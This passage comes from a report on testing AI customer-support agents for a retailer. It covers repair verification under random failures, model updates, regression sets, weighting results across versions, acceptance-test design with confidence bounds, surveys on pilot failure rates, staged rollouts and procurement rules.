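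Random failures also make repairs harder to verify, because the agent may succeed on a second attempt even if the repair did nothing. If it fails on a certain kind of dispute 20% of the time, a useless edit will pass a single retest 80% of the time. The vendor would need 14 successes in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate had dropped below 20%, whereas one rerun is usually enough for a conventional program.

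### When the model changes

A new model can make old repairs unnecessary. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) replayed five past failures of AI agents that maintained a personal archive. With the newer model Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and on three of those the old failure did not return even without its repair. Each condition had only three runs, but the result suggests that a vendor's list of repaired faults may describe a model the vendor no longer uses.

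New models also fail on tasks that their predecessors handled. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open models, all fairly small and released between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points with each update. But on one set of programming problems, where the old models had each solved between 43 and 125, each new model failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

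Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the model can change without the buyer asking. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) simulated this with three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between the first two, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer-support information. Across all the updates studied, large drops in how often answers met a requirement were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt did not state as for those it did. A retailer that wants the agent to give customers a phone number should therefore say so in the prompt.

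The retailer can reduce this risk by choosing a dated model version, if the provider offers one. It can also run the same 50 requests every day to detect a rise in failures. An agent with a 7.2% failure rate will fail on three or four of them on average, and ten or more failures would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 200. If a model judges whether the agent succeeded, the same precautions apply to that model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that a newer Gemini model, although better overall, misjudged 5.7% of the search results that its predecessor had judged correctly.

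### Attempts to apply growth models to agents

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to fit a reliability growth model to an agent's failures across successive repairs. The nearest is *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which derives the Goel–Okumoto formula as a limiting case for agents that rarely fail. But it measures time in steps within a run, not tasks between repairs, so it can't forecast how much the next version will improve. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reviews growth models for forecasting outages of machine-learning services, which are a different kind of failure.

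Pan and colleagues think growth models can be applied to AI by treating retraining and new policies as repairs, but they list models that account for version changes as a direction for research. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), however, argues that reliability engineering assumes people can trace the causes of changes in behavior, and that this assumption fails for agents. This is a serious objection to forecasting the effect of repairs, but it matters less for random sampling, which works whether or not anyone can explain the failures.

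*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) treats a deployed agent's reliability as a hidden state that changes over time, with a separate repair process that costs money and has limited capacity. This approach may suit agents better. Unlike most growth curves, it can represent an agent that gets worse even when nobody has changed it.

### Testing each version

The safest alternative is to test each version on fresh random tasks and apply the bounds for a fixed version. To find out whether an edit helped, the vendor can run the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks. Suppose that on 400 requests, the new version completes 15 that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one completed. The improvement is 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Testing each version on a separate set of 400 requests would give a standard error of about 1.7 points.

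Most of an agent's tasks already succeed, so an edit that damages a small fraction of them can undo a large repair. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, base a rule for accepting edits on this. If *Z* is the current failure rate, *g* the fraction of failures repaired and *l* the fraction of successes broken, the overall success rate changes by

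*Zg* − (1 − *Z*)*l*

The retailer's agent fails on 7.2% of requests, so an edit that fixes a quarter of those failures adds 7.2% × 25%, or 1.8 percentage points, to its success rate. If the edit also breaks 2% of the requests that used to succeed, it subtracts 92.8% × 2%, or 1.9 points, and the agent ends up slightly worse. Cai and colleagues accept an edit only if the measured gain is greater than the largest allowed change on earlier successes, with a margin for sampling error. After accepting an edit, the vendor has to collect new reference results, because the new version succeeds and fails on different tasks.

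A fixed *regression set* takes less work than a fresh sample. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically after any change to the model, prompt templates or document retrieval, and after major changes to the documents. Such a set can show that a change broke something, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. The engineers who edit the agent should not see the set, or they will start tuning the agent to its tasks.

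Regression tests for agents need to do more than compare new answers with stored ones. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), pass rates with exact matching were 26.2 points lower on hidden paraphrases than on the known inputs. The paper's own tests, which describe the behavior an agent has to keep, reduced this gap to 5.8 points but missed 11% of deliberately harmful updates. The vendor also needs to allow for random failures. An agent that fails on 4% of simple returns will fail on about four in a set of 100 even if nothing has changed, so the vendor has to run the old version several times to learn its normal range.

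### Carrying evidence over between versions

If a change is small, discarding every earlier result wastes information. One compromise is to count each old result as a fraction of a new one, which statisticians call using a *power prior*. Suppose the old version failed on 29 of 400 requests and the new one on 5 of 100. If each old result counts as a quarter of a new one, the old test contributes 7.25 failures in 100, and the combined estimate is 12.25 in 200, or 6.1%. The new results alone give 5%, with a larger standard error.

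The data don't show that a quarter is the right fraction, so the tester should choose the fraction beforehand and also report the result with a fraction of zero. The new results can show that the fraction is too high. For example, if the new version had failed on 16 of the 100 requests, when the old rate predicts about 7, the tester would need to drop the old results altogether.

The type of change also limits what a tester can carry over. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the configuration and retesting whatever it affects. That is often hard to determine for an agent, because every request passes through the same model and usually the same prompt. These are reasonable starting rules for the retailer:

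| Change | Earlier results that may still count | New test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or an unexplained jump in daily failures | None | Full random sample from every class |
| Edited system prompt | All classes, at a low weight | Regression set, then a smaller sample from every class |
| New refund tool | Requests that never involve the tool | Random sample of returns, disputes and unusual requests |
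| Refund limit raised from €50 to €100 | Requests that involve no refund above €50 | Random sample of requests for larger refunds |
| New returns policy | Requests that the policy does not affect | Random sample of returns, with an updated success check |
| New judge model in the success check | All runs, once the new judge has scored them again | Human review of a sample of its verdicts |

Even the narrower changes should trigger a rerun of the whole regression set, because a new tool's description can alter how the agent uses its other tools. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) compares editing an agent's harness to changing code in a safety-critical system, and calls for releasing edits gradually and being able to restore the previous version. The retailer and the vendor should agree on the table before testing starts, because a vendor with a release date to meet has a reason to classify every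 change as minor.

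## Running a pilot or acceptance test whose result can be trusted

A *pilot*, or proof of concept, is a limited trial of an agent at the buyer's own organisation before full purchase or deployment. Its requests are real, but it can still overstate reliability, as a demonstration can, because someone chooses the workflow, staff, data and weeks for the trial. Each choice can lower the failure rate the buyer measures.

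### How a pilot flatters an agent

Companies tend to start with work that is easy to hand over. If the retailer pilots its agent on order status and simple returns, it will measure a failure rate of about 2.1% instead of 7.2%. The lower figure is correct if the agent will only ever do that work, but if the retailer plans to use it for everything, the pilot has to include all four classes.

Managers often ask for volunteers to join a pilot, but volunteers may write clearer notes and be more patient with a new tool than their colleagues. A retailer with twelve support teams could instead pick the pilot teams at random. Someone may also tidy the order records before the pilot, which makes disputes easier for the agent to resolve, as it does in a demonstration. The agent should get the records as they normally are. If the retailer plans to clean up all its records, it should do so before the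 test.

The vendor's engineers are often on hand during a pilot and may rewrite a prompt within the hour, while a paying customer may have to wait a week for the same change. The retailer can limit the engineers to the level of support in the contract and log each time they help. Any change they make creates a new version, which affects earlier results as described in the last section.

Staff also repair errors without telling anyone. An employee who sees a refund going to the wrong order will correct it and move on, because the customer is waiting. If staff catch six failures in ten, a 7.2% failure rate looks like 2.9%. The retailer therefore needs to log these repairs and find out how many errors staff would catch in normal service. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting errors. Reviewers occasionally receive a wrong proposal,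 which the software blocks before it can do harm, and the tester counts how many they notice. If the retailer's staff notice 12 of 20, their estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

A short pilot can miss the difficult weeks. Disputed charges made up 12% of requests in ordinary weeks and 27% in sale weeks. If the extra disputed charges replace order-status questions, the agent fails on 6.6% of requests in an ordinary week and 9.5% in a sale week. The test should include both kinds of week, or the retailer should add recorded requests from the last sale. Staff may also catch more errors during a short pilot than they would a year later. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slower and less attentive.

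Finally, vendors choose which pilots to publish. Suppose a vendor runs 20 pilots of 50 representative requests each, with an agent that fails 7.2% of the time. There is a 92% chance that at least one pilot will have a success rate of 98% or better, and the vendor is most likely to use that one as a case study. A buyer should ask for a list of every pilot the vendor started, including those that ended early.

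### What the statistics on failed pilots count

The best-known statistic about pilots, that 95% of them fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA initiative. It spread through a Fortune article that August. Estrada (2025) wrote there that about 5% of pilot programs achieved rapid revenue growth and that most had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss.

BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) soon gave a different version of the figure, as the share of pilots that never reach production, and Chaney (2026) repeated that version in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*. The two versions are not equivalent, since a company can use an agent every day without measuring its effect on profit.

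Neither version matches the survey. Wiblin, who examined the report in 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that 60% of the organisations surveyed had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully deployed one. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. Success meant a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a tool that only broke even counted as a failure.

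The sample was small. Fortune's article mentioned 150 interviews, but Wiblin found only 52 in the report, along with 153 survey responses. He thinks the 5% comes from the interviews alone, which would mean that about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten would fit a true success rate from 7% to 65%. Wiblin also notes that all four authors were working on AI agents, which the report recommends as the solution. Kevin Werbach, a co-author of the *Agent Reliability Profiles* paper, called for the project to release its full data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

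Other surveys give very different numbers. S&P Global (2025) surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024, so its "2025" results describe late 2024. The table also includes ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), and a survey by the automation vendor Jitterbit (2026).

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
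|---|---|---|
| NANDA | All organisations, with or without a pilot | 5% had successfully deployed a custom tool |
| S&P Global | Proofs of concept at the average organisation | 46% scrapped before production |
| ISG | AI use cases that companies had prioritised | 31% in full production |
| Deloitte | Respondents | 25% had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production |
| McKinsey | Respondents at large organisations | 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents |
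| Jitterbit | Organisations that had begun using AI | 2.5% reported project failure or a negative return |

Deployment can also grow without a matching rise in financial return. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37%.

None of these surveys measured how often an agent fails at a task, and an agent's failure rate is only one possible reason for abandoning a pilot. Companies in the S&P survey named cost, data privacy and security as their main obstacles, according to CIO Dive (2025). The retailer might drop an agent that fails once in 200 requests because the licence costs too much, and keep one that fails once in 14 because its customers don't mind. A company with strict acceptance tests may also abandon more pilots than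 a company with none, and so have fewer failures in use.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents already in use, can't supply the missing failure rate either. It surveyed 306 practitioners, concentrating on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. The aim was to learn how successful teams work, so the study did not follow a group of pilots from start to finish and count the failures.

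Their results do show how much these systems depend on people and tight limits. About 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams that described their evaluation methods relied on human checks. Some agents could only read data or draft reports for an engineer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. A buyer who copies one of these agents without the human checks should expect more failures.

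### An acceptance test from claim to decision

The retailer can get a failure rate from its pilot by running it as an acceptance test, in this order:

1. Write a complete claim, like the one for the billing assistant, and include what staff will do once the agent is in service.
2. Fix the success check, the number of tasks and the acceptance rule. Name any narrower use that would be acceptable if the agent misses the main limit.
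3. Let the vendor configure the agent on a separate batch of requests, then freeze the version.
4. Draw the test tasks at random from requests that arrive after the freeze, so that nobody can have tuned the agent on them.
5. Keep the vendor from learning which requests count.
6. Log every human intervention and what would have happened without it.
7. Report the results by class, along with any tasks the agent could not attempt.

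Suppose the retailer hopes to use the agent for all written requests, with nobody checking its work. The main claim is that the agent fails on fewer than 10% of these requests, where a failure is any fault at least serious enough to make the customer write again. The fallback claim is that it fails on fewer than 5% of requests about order status and simple returns. If the agent discloses one customer's data to another, the test ends and the retailer rejects that version.

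Testing two claims gives a bad agent two chances to pass by luck, so the retailer splits the usual 5% risk between them and requires a 97.5% upper confidence bound below each limit. For the main claim, this allows at most 28 failures in 400 tasks.

The test lasts five weeks, including one sale week, and about 6,000 requests arrive. The agent handles a random 400 of them while an employee watches, ready to step in before a mistake reaches the customer. If the employee corrects anything, the run is a failure. These are the results:

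| Task class | Tasks | Failures | Failures that staff repaired | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 204 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Simple returns | 117 | 5 | 4 | 4.3% |
| Disputed charges | 61 | 14 | 10 | 23.0% |
| Unusual or combined requests | 18 | 10 | 4 | 55.6% |
| All requests | 400 | 31 | 19 | 7.75% |

The agent does not meet the main limit, because its 31 failures put the upper bound on its failure rate at 10.8%. Its true failure rate may still be below the limit, since an agent with a true rate of 7.2% would pass this test only about half the time. On the fallback claim, it failed on 7 of 321 tasks (2.2%), with an upper bound of 4.4%, so the retailer accepts it for order status and simple returns and sends everything else to staff. Out of 1,200 requests a week, the agent will handle about 960 and fail on about 21 of those.

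The retailer now also depends on the rule that sorts incoming requests. The table uses the classes this rule assigned, so a dispute misclassified as a return would count against the agent under simple returns. If the retailer replaces the rule, it will have to test the new one.

Without the log of repairs, the retailer would have counted only the 12 failures that reached customers, or 3% of the tasks. That is well within the main limit, so the retailer would have put the agent in charge of every request. With nobody repairing its mistakes, the agent's failure rate would then have been closer to 8%.

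Reporting results by type of request shows the vendor what to improve, but the figures for small classes are rough. The true failure rate on unusual requests, for example, could be anywhere from 31% to 78%. A vendor that improves the agent's handling of disputes can ask for another test, with fresh requests and a new acceptance rule.

### Ways to test on live work

A retailer that doesn't want to expose customers to an untested agent can begin with *shadow running*, in which the agent proposes actions and people do the work. The retailer can then give the agent a small random share of the traffic. In a *staged release*, the retailer increases the agent's share or permissions step by step.

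| Method | What the retailer can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Proposals for real requests, with current records and little risk | How customers respond to the agent, and whether its actions would have worked |
| Small random share | Whole tasks, customers' reactions, and a fair comparison with staff | Most rare failures, and problems that appear only at full volume |
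| Staged release | The effects of higher volume, and how staff and customers adapt | Failures among users or tasks that later stages will add |

Shadow running has much the same weakness as replaying old conversations. If the agent would have asked for a photo and the employee issued a refund, nobody learns what the agent would have done with the photo. A disagreement also doesn't prove the agent was wrong, so someone has to judge each one. Employees should do their own work before they see the agent's proposal, or they may copy its mistakes.

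If the agent received a random 5% of requests, it would handle about 60 a week, or 300 in five weeks. The retailer should assign customers rather than single messages, so that someone who writes twice about one refund stays with the agent. Suppose 11% of the agent's customers write again within a week, compared with 8% of those served by staff. The difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could be due to chance. If the agent discloses a customer's data once in 10,000 requests, the retailer would wait more than three years on average to see a case at this volume.

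A staged release limits the damage from frequent failures but helps much less with rare ones. If the agent gets 5% of requests for one week and 25% for two more, it will have handled 660 requests before full release. A disclosure that occurs in one of every 10,000 requests has only a 6.4% chance of appearing among them. If the retailer starts with its friendliest customers or simplest requests, good results don't show that the agent is ready for the rest. The retailer should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to move the agent back a stage.

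Suman Debnath, a developer-relations director at the cloud company Crusoe, recommends a similar sequence in Chaney's interview, in which agents begin in shadow mode, then assist people, then act under supervision, and only then work alone. Several teams in the study by Pan and colleagues released their agents to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and experts were nearby. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but employees may write very different requests from customers, so the agent's failure rate on employees' requests is not an estimate of its rate on customers' requests.

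### Monitoring for changed use

The test result describes the requests of those five weeks. To find out whether it still applies, the retailer can compare the number of requests in each class with the number its operational profile predicts. If *O* is the observed count for a class and *E* the expected count, the usual measure is

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

| Task class | Expected in a week | Observed | Contribution to χ² |
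|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 600 | 540 | 6.0 |
| Simple returns | 360 | 372 | 0.4 |
| Disputed charges | 180 | 216 | 7.2 |
| Unusual or combined requests | 60 | 72 | 2.4 |
| All requests | 1,200 | 1,200 | 16.0 |

With four classes and independent requests, chance alone would produce a value of 16 or more about once in 900 weeks. Real requests come in clumps, for example after a late delivery, so the retailer should also check how much this value varied from week to week last year. It should use separate expected counts for sale weeks.

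If the agent handled every request, the new mix would raise its failure rate from 7.2% to 8.3%. Under the narrower use the retailer accepted, the rate barely changes, from 2.1% to 2.2%. The main effect is that staff handle 288 requests instead of 240.

Counts by class don't show changes within a class, such as a rise in returns from abroad, so the retailer also needs to check the agent's work. A person who reviews 50 random completed requests a week should find eight or nine failures in eight weeks if the failure rate is still 2.1%, and about 20 if it has risen to 5%. Complaints and repeat contacts may reveal a sudden problem sooner, but they miss customers who leave without complaining.

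### What rules and proposals ask of buyers

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out the current rules for US federal agencies that buy AI. This Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-22, replaced one from the Biden administration. According to the OECD, the rules cover contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, except those for national security systems.

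Under the rules, agencies should, where practicable, seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to the real operating environment, including on their own networks. When they evaluate proposals, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations after the award, they must use data they define themselves. That data should be as similar as possible to the data in actual use, and the vendor should not have access to it.

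Contracts must also let agencies evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. An agency may let the vendor do the testing, but it must monitor the work closely and require enough detail for someone else to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable. Vought encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. Where practicable, agencies should also decide what would make them stop using a system.

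The memorandum doesn't set a sample size or confidence level, or require agencies to draw test tasks at random. An agency could withhold its data from the vendor, test the system on ten tasks that an official picked, and still have little idea how often it will fail.

US banks have less guidance, because in April 2026 the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing the risks of models. Hsu, a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues propose that banks write an "Agent Reliability Profile" for each agent they deploy. The profile states how independently the agent works, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. Each part of the profile has tests that could prove it wrong. For example, a bank's claim that a person approves every important action fails if the approval log shows that people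 accept everything without looking.

A profile can have one of three levels of evidence. At Level 1 the bank documents its agent without running it, at Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. A profile's overall level is that of its weakest part, so an outside test of the agent's permissions can't make up for an untested claim about human approval. The bank sets minimum results before testing, and a critical safety failure blocks the profile even if the average is high. The profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it sooner. A vendor's test results can be part of the evidence but can't replace tests of the agent as the bank has configured it.

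The proposal is a working draft from September 2026 and does not provide everything the retailer needs. Hsu and colleagues define reliability mainly as staying within set limits, but an agent can do that and still give a wrong answer. Their profiles include tests of correctness, but the recommended scenarios mix routine work with difficult, hostile and out-of-scope tasks. To get a failure probability, an assessor would have to weight the results by how often each kind of task occurs in actual use.

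### The vendor's objections

At the earlier prices of €20 to prepare a task and €1 to run it, a 400-task test costs €8,400, which a vendor may say is too much. But if an ordinary failure costs the retailer €5, an agent that fails on 7.2% of all requests would cost it that much in about 19 weeks. The test is worth the money for this retailer, but it might not be for a company with 50 requests a week or one whose staff check every draft anyway. Such a company could accept a looser limit and run fewer tasks. If the vendor pays to extend the test to 800 tasks, an agent with a 7.2% failure rate would have almost an 80% chance of meeting the retailer's 10% limit, up from about 50% with 400 tasks.

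The vendor may not want to reveal its prompts, and the retailer may not be free to share its customers' messages. The retailer can test the agent without reading the prompts, as long as it knows they haven't changed. The vendor can prove this by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the files. Where possible, the agent should run inside the retailer's own systems, and the retailer can send the vendor the results by class and a few failures with personal details removed. Once the vendor has seen those failures, they can be used as regression tests but not as fresh test tasks.

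If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will receive the requests and could give the test extra attention or have a person help with the hard cases. The retailer can make this harder by sending other live requests through the agent too, and waiting until the agent has finished to choose which 400 count. The contract should also forbid the vendor from using undisclosed human help or tuning the agent on the requests.

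The objection about setup is partly justified. An agent that has never seen the retailer's returns policy can't apply it, and connecting an agent to old software can take months. Pan and colleagues found two teams that had spent months collecting and labelling test data, and another whose agents differed too much between clients for a standard benchmark to be feasible. These difficulties justify giving the vendor time to configure the agent before the freeze, but not letting it choose the test tasks. Using live requests avoids some of the work of preparing test data, since their records and payment history already exist.

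Some tasks may still be impossible to run, for instance because the agent has no access to a supplier's system. The retailer should keep those tasks in the report instead of replacing them with easier ones. If 20 of the 400 tasks never run, counting only the observed failures could understate the failure rate across all 400 by up to 5 percentage points. If the agent won't have access to that system after deployment either, the 20 tasks count as failures, unless the retailer excludes such requests from the claim and sends them to staff.
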